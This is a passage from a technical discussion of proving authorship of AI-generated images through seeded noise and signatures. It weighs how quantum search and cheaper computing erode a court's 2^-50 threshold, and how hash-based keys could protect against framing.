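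The judge's limit of $2^{-50}$ is a weaker point. Grover's search would reduce $2^{50}$ attempts to about $2^{25}$, or 34 million, although each attempt would have to run the image model, or at least the noise comparison, on a quantum computer. Ordinary computers are also improving, and if their power for a given price doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. This takes ten bits off every security level, so $2^{128}$ attempts would still be infeasible but $2^{50}$ would become affordable. A later court could set a stricter limit without any change to Alice's picture, but it would then rely even more on the fitted curve.

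Protection against framing would need more work. If the signature scheme is broken, Alice's signatures on her claims fail, and so do the verifiable random functions in the published specification, which use RSA or elliptic curves. She could register a hash-based public key next to her identifier from the start, so that both her seeds and her signed claims depend only on hash functions. She would still have to preserve the model, the software and a way to reproduce how a 2026 graphics card rounds numbers.
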